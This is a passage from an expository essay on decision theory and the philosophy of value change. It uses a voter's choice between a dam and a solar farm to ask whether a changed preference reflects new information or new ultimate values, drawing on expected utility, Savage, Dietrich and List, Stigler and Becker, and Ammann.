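# Preferences about particular futures and the axioms behind them: what changes when values change

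## What can change when someone comes to want a different future

In philosophy and economics, to have a preference is to rank one thing above another, or to rank the two equally. People have preferences about small matters, such as brands of toothpaste, and about large ones, such as what their country should look like in fifty years. Someone who comes to want a different future may have learned something about the world, so that she now expects a different plan to serve the aims she always had. Or her aims may have changed. Decision theorists, who study the reasoning behind choices, and moral philosophers both make this distinction, but in different terms.

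For example, a voter in a river valley that is short of electricity might be asked to choose between a dam and a solar farm. She ranks futures by how many people live healthy lives. For years she has backed the dam because she expects its steady power to keep clinics and water pumps running through the night, but at the next vote she backs the solar farm.

A voter who switches from the dam to the solar farm may have changed her forecast or her values, and her ballot looks the same in either case. In the first case, a public health officer has convinced her that the reservoir will breed mosquitoes and that malaria will undo whatever good the clinics do. She still ranks futures by healthy lives, but she now thinks the solar farm leads to more of them. In the second case, her forecast is unchanged and she still expects more healthy people with the dam, but she now ranks futures by how much of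 the wild river survives in them. Real voters usually weigh several standards at once, so a real switch would be messier than this.

Keeping the two explanations apart requires defining some terms. An outcome is a complete way the world could go, described in every respect the agent cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend. If she likes lemonade better on a hot day than on a cold one, "I drink lemonade" leaves out too much for her to rank it. The outcome has to be at least "I drink lemonade in hot weather", and it must also include who drinks it with her if that matters. Likewise, for the voter, "the valley gets a dam" is an event that belongs to many outcomes, some with malaria and some without.

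A concrete preference is a preference for a particular plan, policy or state of affairs that a person holds partly because of what she expects it to lead to. The voter's support for the dam is an example. An ultimate criterion is a standard that a person uses to rank complete outcomes and does not hold for the sake of any further standard. The voter's ultimate criterion is, at first, healthy lives. Strictly speaking, value change is a change in ultimate criteria, though many writers use the phrase for any lasting shift in what a person supports.

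### Means and ends

These terms rest on the old distinction between means and ends. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, illustrates it in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* with a trip to the shops. Someone wants chocolate and plans to drive to the supermarket to get it, so she pockets her car keys. Then she hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, so she takes the keys out again and orders a chocolate pizza. The keys, the car and the drive had instrumental value. She wanted them only for what she expected them to lead to, and she stopped wanting them when she stopped expecting it. The chocolate represents a terminal value, something she wants regardless of any further consequences.

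The chocolate is only a stand-in, since one can ask what she wants it for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) asks similar questions about a moral example. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that may be good because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the answer has to be "it just is", because if some things are good only because of others, something must be good in itself. The voter wants the dam for the power, the power for the clinics and the clinics for people's health. If a neighbour asks why health matters, she replies that it just does. Another voter might want people healthy only because healthy people are happier, and for him health would be one more link in the chain. The argument assumes that the chain neither loops nor goes on for ever, which not every decision theorist accepts.

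The encyclopedia entry is about what is good for its own sake, no matter who wants it, while Yudkowsky is writing about what an agent wants for its own sake. An agent can want something worthless, so an ultimate criterion is a fact about the agent whether or not the criterion is good.

Yudkowsky also points out a problem with the simple definition. Someone wants to save his sister from pneumonia for her own sake, but he would withhold penicillin if her recovery would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, so his wish seems to be conditional on consequences after all. Yudkowsky's solution is to attach terminal value to whole outcomes instead of individual events. His model agent has a list of possible outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function that gives each outcome a number, and a probability for each outcome given each action. "Sister recovers, black hole follows" is one outcome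 with a very low utility. Without the black hole, the sister's survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0, and her chance of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. The agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results. The expected utility is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it, so he gives her the penicillin.

In this model, only the utility function contains terminal values, while instrumental value comes from the probabilities. If the agent becomes convinced that penicillin causes pneumonia, penicillin immediately loses its value for him, though his utility function hasn't changed. Yudkowsky treats instrumental value as a mere shortcut in planning, useful as long as one sort of event reliably leads to another. People want to get into their cars so that they can drive them, so nobody rips the door off with a steam shovel to get in. But human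 beings may not always stop valuing something so promptly when it no longer serves their goals. A voter who has backed dams for twenty years could go on liking them after her reasons are gone, and by then even she might mistake her liking for a terminal value.

Most preferences that people voice about policy combine a prediction and a criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example of someone choosing between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks. Her preference depends on whether she means to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture, and on what she believes wood and bricks are good for. People who share a criterion can therefore still disagree about policy. In Yudkowsky's example, two people argue about banning guns because one expects a ban to lower crime and the other expects it to raise crime. Both want less crime, probably as a means to human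 lives and happiness. People can also agree on policy without sharing a criterion, as when a lover of wild rivers and a voter afraid of malaria both oppose a dam. Yudkowsky remarks that "We should ban guns" and "We should save lives" feel much the same to the person who believes them, so people can't tell from the feeling that one of them is a means.

### Two senses of "axiom"

An ultimate criterion can be called an axiom of value because an agent uses it, together with beliefs, to derive other preferences, and does not derive it from anything else. "Healthy lives are what matters" is an axiom in this substantive sense. Decision theorists also use "axiom" to mean a formal requirement on any ranking, whatever the ranking favours. "Rationality condition" is a less confusing name for such a requirement.

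The best-known set of rationality conditions comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in 1944. They apply to preferences over lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and there are four of them:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options, preferring one or ranking them equally.
- Transitivity: if she ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, she ranks C at least as high as A.
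- Continuity: given a worst, a middling and a best option, there is some gamble between the worst and the best that she ranks equal to having the middling one for certain.
- Independence: if she ranks B at least as high as A, she still does so after someone mixes each of them with the same chance of the same third option.

All four axioms have critics. Many philosophers drop completeness because it is doubtful that a rational person must be able to compare a world in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people reach the age of sixty. Transitivity has a stronger defence. Someone who will swap A for B, and B for C, and then pay to swap C for A, ends up with A again and less money. Critics of continuity say that no chance of winning $10 could be worth a risk of death, though the same people would accept the small risk of crossing a street to pick up a $10 note.

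Many people violate independence in an example that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. One ticket is drawn from a hundred. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. But if the prize on those 66 tickets is cut to nothing in both options, many people prefer the gamble. Under independence, the cut should make no difference because it is the same in both options. Yet few of those who choose this way feel that they have made a mistake.

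Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if she ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Utilities measure the relative sizes of the gaps between options as well as their order. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The starting point and the unit are arbitrary, so the utilities of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could be 0, 3/4 and 1, or 1, 4 and 5.

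The theorem does not require anyone to prefer a particular option, such as Cardiff. A voter who ranks futures by healthy lives can meet all four conditions, and she can still meet them if she later ranks futures by wild rivers instead. Even someone who ranks futures by the number of dams can meet them. The conditions constrain the form of a ranking but leave its content open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly calls normative decision theory "a minimal account of rationality", one that leaves aside which desires are appropriate. The conditions also do not govern the move from one ranking to another, so a voter does not break any of them merely by changing her ultimate criterion.

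Form and content are not completely separate. Suppose the voter gives health absolute priority and lets the river decide only between futures with equally many healthy people. She will then refuse any chance of fewer healthy people, however small, in return for a saved river, so her ranking violates continuity. A formal condition thus rules out a moral view about what may be traded for what. Content also matters in how outcomes are described. A defender of the people in Allais's example can say that, because of the regret, winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 is worse than simply winning nothing. Once the description includes the regret, the violation disappears. With enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, one could make almost any pattern of choice satisfy the conditions. The conditions therefore constrain choice only if something limits which differences between outcomes may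 count, and such a limit is no longer purely formal.

### Knowledge, reasoning and options

A capability gain is an increase in an agent's knowledge, its reasoning power or the range of actions open to it. These often grow together, but they may not all bear on an ultimate criterion in the same way. The philosopher Richard Arneson's definition of "ideally considered preferences", quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates knowledge from reasoning. These are the preferences a person would have after thorough deliberation, with full pertinent information, in a calm mood, thinking clearly and making no errors of reasoning. The definition does not mention a wider range of actions.

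The most familiar change is in what the voter knows. When she hears about the mosquitoes, she revises her forecast, and her concrete preference changes with it. Similarly, someone who buys fluoride toothpaste to prevent cavities may stop wanting it if they stop believing that fluoride prevents them.

Better reasoning can have the same effect without any new information. The voter may have known for years that still water breeds mosquitoes and that a dam makes still water, but never connected the two facts. She may also find, on thinking harder, that she prefers one complete future to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Transitivity requires her to give up at least one of these preferences, but it does not determine which. The problem in this case is in how she ranks outcomes, not in her forecasts.

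Changes in the available options are the hardest to classify. Suppose nobody had offered the valley a solar farm until this year. The voter could then switch from the dam to the solar farm without changing her forecasts or her criterion, because she would always have ranked the solar farm higher. A new option can also reverse someone's choice between the existing ones, even if he doesn't take it. A guest stays at a friend's house for tea when the alternative is to go home, but on the next visit, when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, he hurries home. His criterion need not have changed, since he has learned something about his friend from the offer, and tea in that house is no longer the same outcome.

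An option that nobody had imagined is a harder case. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, in *Preference Change*, observe that most models of rational action fix all possible states and actions in advance and let preferences change only when beliefs do. They propose a formal model in which preferences can also change when unforeseen possibilities come to light, or without any change in belief that anyone could specify or measure. If the voter had never considered a possibility, she had no settled ranking of it, and when she ranks it now, it is not obvious whether she is extending her old criterion or adopting a new one.

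The voter's switch raises two questions. The first is whether she, or anyone watching her, can tell if her forecast changed or her ultimate criterion did. Some writers hold that what people call a change of values is usually only a change of means, and if they are right, she may be wrong about this even in her own case. The second is whether becoming better informed, better at reasoning and freer to act could change the criterion itself, or only her view of what would satisfy it.

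## Beliefs, ultimate rankings and derived preferences

Decision theorists write the calculation from the penicillin example as a general formula for the expected utility of an option A:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

Here o ranges over all complete outcomes, P(o | A) is the probability of o given option A, and U(o) is the utility of o. An agent's ultimate criterion appears only in U, but her concrete preferences depend on both U and P.

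If U stays fixed, the ranking of options can change only if the probabilities or the options change, since the formula contains nothing else. A new option can rank first, but it cannot by itself reverse the order of two old options, because the expected utility of each does not depend on what else is available. So if a voter used to rank the dam above leaving the valley alone and now ranks them the other way round, either she has changed her mind about what one of them would lead to or her utilities have changed, even if the ballot also has a new option.

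The philosopher Richard Jeffrey modelled how learning changes a ranking of this kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his model. People in it rank propositions, such as "the valley gets a dam". The value of a proposition is the average utility of the possible worlds in which it is true, weighted by their probabilities. When someone becomes certain that A is true, the new value of any proposition X is the old value of "X and A". If the voter becomes certain that the reservoir will breed mosquitoes, she now values the dam as much as she previously valued a dam with mosquitoes. In principle, someone could have asked her a year earlier what she would think of the dam if it bred mosquitoes, and her answer should match her preference now.

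A person's desire for an option can change when she learns something that the option does not affect. Winning a trip to Florida in a lottery does not affect the weather there, but a person who hears that a hurricane is coming will want the prize less. Jeffrey's original model covers only beliefs that become certain, and later versions extend it to beliefs that merely become more likely.

### A survey and a change of heart

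Suppose the dam has two possible outcomes. If few mosquitoes breed in the reservoir, the clinics run day and night and the valley is healthy. The voter gives this good outcome a utility of 1. If many mosquitoes breed, malaria cancels the benefit, and she gives this bad outcome a utility of 0. The solar farm is certain to lead to a middling outcome, in which the clinics close at dusk but there is no malaria and the river stays wild. She gives this outcome a utility of 0.6, meaning she is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble with a 0.6 chance of the good outcome and a 0.4 chance of the bad one.

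At first she thinks the dam has a 0.8 chance of turning out well. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which is higher than the solar farm's 0.6, so she backs the dam. Then a survey of the valley's water convinces her that the chance is only 0.5. The dam's expected utility falls to 0.5, so she switches to the solar farm.

Suppose instead that there is no survey. She still gives the dam a 0.8 chance of turning out well, but she has spent a summer walking by the river and has come to value it for its own sake. The middling outcome is the only one in which the river stays wild, so its utility rises to 0.85. The solar farm now has the higher expected utility, 0.85 against 0.8, and she switches to it as she did after the survey.

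An observer who wants to know which of these things happened can offer her a hypothetical choice that doesn't depend on her forecast. She imagines an urn with a hundred balls, some of them white, and chooses between drawing a ball and having the middling outcome for certain. A white ball gets her the good outcome and any other ball gets her the bad one, whatever she believes about mosquitoes. The observer varies the number of white balls until she is indifferent. Because he states the odds, her answer depends only on her utilities.

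| | At first | After the survey | After the change of heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the dam turns out well | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Expected utility of the dam | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Expected utility of the solar farm | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| Her vote | Dam | Solar farm | Solar farm |
| White balls at which she is indifferent | 60 | 60 | 85 |

The survey leaves her point of indifference at 60 white balls, while the change of heart moves it to 85.

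The observer can try to measure her forecast in a similar way. He offers her a choice between a prize if the dam turns out well and the same prize if she draws a white ball, and again varies the number of white balls. She should be indifferent at 80 white balls at first and at 50 after the survey. If she has only had a change of heart, she should still be indifferent at 80. This method assumes that the prize is worth the same to her whether or not the mosquitoes come, so the two measurements together may not tell him everything he needs.

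### When the stakes depend on the state of the world

Suppose the prize is $100. In a malaria year the voter will need money for medicine, so $100 will be worth more to her than in a healthy year. She may then prefer a bet on the mosquitoes to a bet against them even though she thinks the two equally likely, and the observer will wrongly conclude that she expects mosquitoes.

Decision theorists call a utility of this sort state-dependent. A state is a way the world might be that the agent does not control, such as whether the valley's water suits mosquitoes. State-dependence causes problems well beyond bets for money. With two states, an option's expected utility is the first state's probability times the utility of the option's outcome in that state, plus the same product for the second state. Choices depend only on these products, so one can raise a state's probability and lower the utilities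 in that state to match without changing any choice.

For example, suppose someone gives each of two states a probability of 0.5. Suppose we change her probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, and multiply all her utilities in the first state by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and all her utilities in the second by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Since 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5, every option has the same expected utility as before. No choice between options can therefore distinguish the original person from the altered one.

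In the valley, this means that someone could mistake a change of values for a change of forecast. After the survey, the voter gives a probability of 0.5 to water that does not suit mosquitoes and 0.5 to water that does, and her utilities are unchanged. A neighbour who began with the same views but never saw the survey still puts these probabilities at 0.8 and 0.2. However, she now thinks that how people fare matters more when disease is about, so a given difference in outcomes counts four times as much in a valley with mosquitoes as in one without. Her utilities are the voter's multiplied by 0.625 if the water does not suit mosquitoes and by 2.5 if it does. For her the dam is worth 0.8 × 0.625 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0 = 0.5, and the solar farm is worth 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The voter assigns the same values to both, and the two women will agree about every other option too.

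Multiplying all the utilities in a state by the same number does not change their relative positions within that state, so the neighbour is still indifferent at 60 white balls. The observer would wrongly conclude from the urn that her criterion has not changed.

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory derives both probabilities and utilities from choices, avoided the problem by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Only one set of probabilities then fits a person's choices, but the choices do not show that the assumption is true. Savage conceded in correspondence with the mathematician Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, and said he would live with it until something better came along. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, kept Savage's framework but let utility vary with events, and the probabilities were no longer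 unique. They needed a separate, economic reason for treating one set as the agent's own.

If an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, then $100 in a malaria year and $100 in a healthy year are two different outcomes, and utility depends only on the outcome. I think describing outcomes this completely only moves the problem.

Savage's method relies on options that have the same outcome in every state, but no such options exist once the state is part of the outcome. For example, the valley cannot have a dam and be healthy in the state where the reservoir fills with mosquitoes. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* calls options that pair a state with an outcome it rules out "incoherent acts" and discusses three ways of dealing with them. Each limits what choice experiments can reveal about beliefs. The observer's urn has the same defect, because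 the voter has to imagine that a white ball keeps malaria out of a valley whose water suits mosquitoes, which no ball could do.

Imagined choices may still be useful as evidence. The observer could ask the voter and her neighbour to suppose that a device decides, at odds he states, which kind of water the valley has. Each may improve the result from bad to middling for only one kind of water, and must choose which in advance. The voter, who cares equally about both cases, is indifferent when the device gives each kind of water an even chance. The neighbour is indifferent only when mosquito-free water has a chance of 0.8, because she cares four times as much about the other case. Their answers differ, but nobody can build the device, so neither will ever face the consequences of her answer.

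The observer could also ask each woman how likely she thinks the mosquitoes are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways of taking such answers. If they are another kind of behaviour, other preferences may shape them, such as a wish for privacy or status, so they may be untrue. For example, a voter who is embarrassed about her change of heart might well cite the survey. If the answers are instead reports based on privileged access to one's own mind, it becomes hard to explain how they could ever be false. But with two states, the observer needs only one reliable figure for a woman's probability, because her choices then fix how much more she cares about one state than about the other.

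### Tastes that change within a stable ranking

The voter's summer by the river raises a different problem, because people can often foresee that an experience will change what they enjoy. A complete outcome can include such changes. *Modelling change in individual characteristics* (Dietrich 2012) offers a general framework for them, which covers any characteristic that comes in levels, such as a taste for Mozart, sympathy for another person or addiction to alcohol. Experiences move the person from one level to another.

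A person's current level of altruism is not enough to predict her next one. In Dietrich's example, a bad experience would make a very altruistic person much less altruistic. If she has a good experience first, she may stay exactly as altruistic as she was, but her altruism becomes more deeply rooted, and the same bad experience then lowers it only to a medium level. Dietrich therefore describes a person by a "constitution", which includes her current level and whatever determines how she will respond to later experiences.

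In the simplest version, the constitution is a level s with a strength x, and an experience pulls the person towards a level t with a strength y. Her new level is the weighted average (xs + yt)/(x + y), and her new strength is x + y. Suppose the voter's fondness for the river is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a strength of 3, and each walk pulls her towards 0.8 with a strength of 1. The first walk takes her to (3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8)/4 = 0.35, the second to 0.44 and the third to 0.5. Each walk adds less than the one before because past experience has more weight in the average.

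Dietrich also shows that some plausible assumptions about change imply, surprisingly, that the order of two successive experiences makes no difference to the level towards which they pull a person. The assumptions are that each experience pulls her towards the same level wherever she starts, that any two experiences in a row also count as an experience, and that an experience repeated without end eventually swamps everything that came before it and leaves any later experience with no effect. Anyone who believes that a kindness followed by a betrayal pulls people towards a different level from a betrayal followed by a kindness has to give up at least one of these assumptions. Dietrich does not claim that reason requires them, and he remarks that we cannot work out from principles of rationality alone how someone's feelings or taste for wine will change.

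None of these changes need affect an ultimate criterion. Dietrich (2008), an earlier version of the paper, stresses that a person's characteristics can change while her preferences over full histories, which cover everything that ever happens to her, stay the same. How much she enjoys a glass of wine depends on her taste at the time, which depends on what she has drunk before, but the same formula can add up her enjoyment in every history. Because people have to learn to enjoy Bordeaux, someone who ranks whole histories may drink a few glasses that she does not enjoy for the sake of later ones that she will.

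Sympathy can work in the same way. In another of Dietrich's examples, two people play a game over many rounds. In each round, both get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player's utility in a round is her own payoff plus s times the other player's, where s is her current sympathy for him. If he cooperates, she gets 2 + 2s by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 3s by cooperating and 1 + s by defecting. Either way, cooperation is better for her once s is above one half. Her sympathy grows when he cooperates and shrinks when he defects. Many versions of the game have an equilibrium in which both players always cooperate, at first to win each other's sympathy and later because they like each other. To an onlooker, she would seem to change from calculating to affectionate, but the same formula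 ranks every complete history of the game for her from the first round to the last.

Dietrich's framework can also represent a change in the ranking of complete histories, if that ranking depends on a characteristic. A man may rank a sober life above a life of drinking when his addiction is weak, and reverse the ranking when it is strong. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. If he foresees the change, he would want to stop his later self from drinking, whereas the woman who is learning to like Bordeaux is happy to let her later self choose the wine.

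The voter's change could be of either kind. She may always have ranked futures partly by whether people get to keep the things they have come to love. In that case the walks changed only a taste, and the middling outcome rose from 0.6 to 0.85 because a future in which she loves the river and keeps it was always worth that much to her. If she used to rank futures by healthy lives alone, her old criterion can't explain the rise, so the criterion itself has changed. The two cases are hard to tell apart because, after the fact, one can nearly always credit a person with some standing ranking that covers her new taste. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued for explaining apparent changes of taste with stable preferences.

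### When different properties become salient

Preferences can also shift back and forth within a day, without any lasting change in taste. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List 2010) explains such shifts with a three-part model. The first part is the properties an option may have, such as being healthy or sweet. The second is the person's motivational state, which is the set of properties that currently move her, called salient properties. The third is a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. She prefers one option to another if the first option's combination of salient properties ranks higher. Dietrich and List set uncertainty aside, so the model doesn't use probabilities.

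In their example, someone is choosing a cake, and her weighing relation ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy" alone, then "sweet" alone, then neither. When both properties are salient, she prefers a healthy, unsweet cake to a sweet, unhealthy one. When only sweetness is salient, she prefers the sweet, unhealthy cake. Her preference reverses although her weighing relation stays the same. The voter might similarly rank "healthy people and a wild river" first, then healthy people alone, then a wild river alone. If the dam is sure to bring health and the solar farm is sure to save the river, she backs the dam as long as health is salient. If a film about the river makes her stop thinking about health, she backs the solar farm.

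Dietrich and List argue that their model, despite its freedom, makes testable predictions once someone adds a hypothesis about any of its parts. For instance, if no more than three properties can be salient at once, a person can sort options into at most eight ranks, because three properties allow only eight combinations. The model also cannot explain some changes. Suppose the voter's weighing relation puts a wild river below having neither property, because she regards wild rivers as dangerous. No shift in salience can then make her prefer the solar farm for the river's sake. That would require a change in her weighing relation, which Dietrich and List treat as stable.

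Dietrich and List give several reasons to doubt that such shifts can always be explained as responses to new information, as many economists would explain them. Someone who updates her beliefs in the standard way must already have given some probability to everything she later learns, so standard updating cannot describe a person who hears of turmeric for the first time. Learning also rules possibilities out for good, whereas people switch from one preference to another and back again. And people sometimes protect themselves from their own future preferences, as when a man who is fighting alcoholism stays out of a bar because he predicts that the wine will tempt him once he is inside. If entering the bar merely gave him information, he would have no such reason to avoid it. And if he were confident that the information would favour drinking, he would already prefer to drink. One could save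 the informational account by distinguishing options ever more finely, but the person would then need beliefs and preferences about an implausibly large number of them.

Dietrich and List find it more promising to keep preferences stable by assuming that a person's fundamental preferences are about options as she perceives them, and that her perception varies with the context. Someone who sees no difference between a caffè latte and a flat white is indifferent between them. If she starts to notice the difference, she may prefer one without any change in her fundamental preferences. Both descriptions fit the same choices, and they suggest that psychologists may have to decide between them.

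Whether a change in salience is a change of criterion depends partly on this. If the criterion is the weighing relation, a change in salience never changes it. Another of Dietrich and List's examples makes that hard to accept. They take one round of the game above, with the same payoffs, and give every player a weighing relation that adds up the salient payoffs. Only his own payoff is salient to a selfish player, so he values defecting against a cooperator at 3 and mutual cooperation at 2. Both payoffs are salient to an unselfish player, so he values mutual cooperation at 4 and the lone defection still at 3. The two players have the same weighing relation. If it were the whole of their criterion, a lifelong egoist who became a utilitarian would not have changed his criterion, even though it is hard to think of a clearer case of such a change.

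Unlike the voter who has just seen the film, the egoist knows what the other player gets, and a reminder would not change his preference. If someone reminds the voter about the clinics and she goes back to favouring the dam, her attention had lapsed but her criterion stayed the same. If she has the clinics fully in mind and they no longer matter to her, her criterion has changed. The same distinction applies to Dietrich and List's example of a man who stops caring about rich food after suffering from gallstones. He may still value the taste but think it is not worth the pain, or the taste may have stopped mattering to him.

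This test requires the person to have every relevant property in view at once, which may never happen. Dietrich and List allow for some properties to crowd others out. They cite the social researcher Richard Titmuss's comparison of voluntary blood donation in Britain with paid donation in the United States, which suggested that people who attend to the money may lose sight of the good they do to others. If thinking about money always stops a donor from being moved by the patients, she never weighs the two together. She has one ranking when she thinks about the money and another when she doesn't, and her weighing relation may not rank the full combination of properties. In that case there may be no fact about which ranking is her ultimate criterion.

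## Telling new criteria from new information

If an unchanged ranking can nearly always explain a new preference, perhaps ultimate criteria never change, and people who seem to have new values have only found new ways to achieve the same ends. Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) defends a similar view.

The title of Stigler and Becker's paper, "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum", is a Latin proverb that means there is no disputing about tastes. People usually take it to mean that argument has to stop once two people find that they simply like different things, because tastes are "the unchallengeable axioms of a man's behavior". Stigler and Becker preferred a reading on which tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. On this reading, if people start to behave differently,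 an economist should look for a change in prices or incomes, however well hidden.

### Music, heroin and fixed tastes

The economist Alfred Marshall remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker explain the listener's growing love of music without any change in taste. In their model, he wants music appreciation, which he produces from his own time and skill. His utility function U(M, Z) depends on his music appreciation M and on everything else he enjoys, Z, and it stays the same all his life.

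How much appreciation he gets from an hour depends on his skill, or "music capital", which builds up through education and past listening. No shop sells appreciation, but it still costs him something, and economists call a cost of this sort a shadow price:

shadow price of appreciation = w / MP − A

Here w is the hourly wage he gives up to listen, MP is the additional appreciation he gets from one more hour, and A is the value of the time he will save later because listening now trains his ear. As his ear improves, MP rises and appreciation tends to get cheaper, so he consumes more of it.

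For example, suppose an hour of his time is worth $20, and ignore A. As a beginner he gets 2 units of appreciation from an hour, so each unit costs him $10. Ten years later he gets 5 units from an hour, so each costs him $4. If the lower price leads him to go from 10 units a week to 20, he spends 4 hours a week on music instead of 5. If he goes from 10 units to 40, he spends 8 hours. So he always consumes more appreciation, but whether he spends more time on music depends on how strongly he responds to the price. Someone who says only that his taste for music has grown has no reason to expect this.

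Heroin works the other way round. Stigler and Becker suppose that users want euphoria, and that the more they have now, the harder it is to produce later. Euphoria becomes more expensive, so users get less of it. But if they are unwilling to cut back much, they need more and more heroin, so their use grows although their tastes stay the same. A tax on heroin would therefore reduce addicts' use only slightly, whereas a tax on something like music would reduce its use a lot.

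Stigler and Becker treat custom, advertising and fashion in a similar way. Older people keep to their old ways because they have fewer years left to benefit from learning new ones. Advertisements change what buyers believe they will get from a product. People who follow fashion want social distinction all along, and only the clothes that confer it change.

Stigler and Becker thought it more fruitful to assume that tastes are fixed, because a change in tastes can be used to explain any behaviour. They did not claim to have proved the assumption. Critics make the same complaint about fixed tastes. An article in Mises Daily, which the free-market Mises Institute publishes, objects that Stigler and Becker rule out changes of taste by definition. If someone liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year, Stigler and Becker can say that only his "consumption capital" has changed,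 and nobody ever observes the constant taste behind it.

This is only partly fair. Predictions about the effects of a tax can turn out false, and Stigler and Becker explain how to estimate the sensitivity of an addict's demand from price changes. But a model that fits people's behaviour may still be wrong about what goes on inside them. Heroin acts on the brain, which a person's wants depend on, so it would be surprising if years of use left all his basic wants unchanged. Stigler and Becker also say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, which is a large gap in a theory that gives everyone the same tastes.

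Their account would fit the voter in the river valley if her summer of walks had trained her eye, so that an hour by the river now gives her more pleasure than it used to. To test this, one could ask what she would prefer if she were about to emigrate for good and would never hear about the valley again. She would then get no pleasure from the river, so if her skill at enjoying it is the whole explanation, she should go back to preferring the dam. If she still wants the river to stay wild, a defender of fixed tastes could say that she enjoys the thought of having saved it, but that enjoyment would have been added to the account only to explain her answer.

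### The yellow box and the poetry lover

Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, objects to rescues of this kind while defending the claim that human values are malleable. She counts replacing, adding and refining a value as value change. For example, Clara refines a value when she goes from thinking that honesty means not knowingly saying false things to thinking that it also rules out misleading people with true statements. Her notion of value change is broader than a change in ultimate criteria, since Clara may only have come to see more clearly what she cared about all along.

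Ammann's main argument is that people start life with an incomplete picture of the world, so they eventually meet situations they had never conceived of and had no attitude to. She infers that they can form an attitude only by changing their values, but such a change doesn't always seem necessary. A voter who ranks futures by the number of healthy lives can rank a future with a new disease once she knows how many people it will make ill, even if she had never imagined the disease. Ammann's argument is stronger when the old criterion gives no answer. For instance, she expects that artificial wombs, if anyone builds them, will affect what people value about parenthood in ways that nobody can predict now.

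She also considers the objection that only "shallow" values change, always in the service of "fundamental" ones. In one of her two examples, much like the case of the car keys and the supermarket, a woman who likes chocolates loses interest in a yellow box when she learns that there are none left in it. In the other, a man called Garry sets out to appreciate poetry and succeeds. Perhaps he has merely found another way to get the pleasure he wanted from the start, and has not acquired a new value.

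Ammann does not dispute the objection if "fundamental" only means "unlikely to change", as with the wish not to be hungry, because something unlikely to change can still change. She disagrees with those who think that fundamental values are fixed. She replies that one can always postulate a higher value that stayed the same. For example, a liking for chocolates explains the interest in the box, a liking for tasty food explains the liking for chocolates, and a desire for pleasure explains the liking for tasty food. Because one can build such a hierarchy for any change, she thinks it explains nothing.

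Ammann adds that the values at the top of such a hierarchy predict very little. Someone who knows only that Garry seeks pleasure can't tell whether he will like jazz. She also thinks that describing values so abstractly makes people worse at valuing things. Garry will probably want to read some poetry if his friend Harriet tells him in detail what she finds marvellous about it, but probably not if she calls it an effective strategy for seeking pleasure.

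The charge of explaining too much works against someone who looks for a value to explain a change after it happens, but it is much weaker against someone who names the fixed value in advance. The chocolate explanation isn't empty, because we can see what would refute it. If the woman wants the chocolates, she will follow them to a red box and won't keep the yellow one for its colour.

One could do the same for Garry. Suppose that before he opens a book of poems, a friend writes down that Garry ranks lives by how much he enjoys them. If the friend is right, Garry will not persist with poems that distress him unless he expects doing so to bring him enjoyment later, and he will give up poetry for a pill he knows is more enjoyable and just as safe. If he understands the offer and turns the pill down, the friend was wrong.

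The friend has to write down something specific. No choice would count against "Garry maximises his utility", whether the friend writes it before the change or after. So Ammann's complaint about prediction still applies to anyone who names an abstract value in advance. Stigler and Becker fall in between. They insist that everyone has the same tastes, so they can't invent a special taste for each person whose behaviour puzzles them. But they decide what people supposedly want, such as euphoria or social distinction, after seeing the behaviour.

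Harriet's case is different. Garry may be unwise to think of poetry as a means to pleasure, even if that is what it is for him, because people who aim directly at pleasure may get less of it.

Even if the friend's prediction came true, it would show only that Garry's interest in poetry was a new means, not that he will always rank lives by enjoyment or that everyone's changes are like his.

### Whether the hierarchy has a top

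Both sides of this dispute talk as if each chain of values ends somewhere. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that it has to, at least for moral principles, meaning general claims about what people ought to do. Cohen (2003), in *Facts and principles*, was opposing philosophers such as John Rawls, who rested basic principles of justice partly on facts about society. As Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, remarks, the basic argument is simple. It has three premises:

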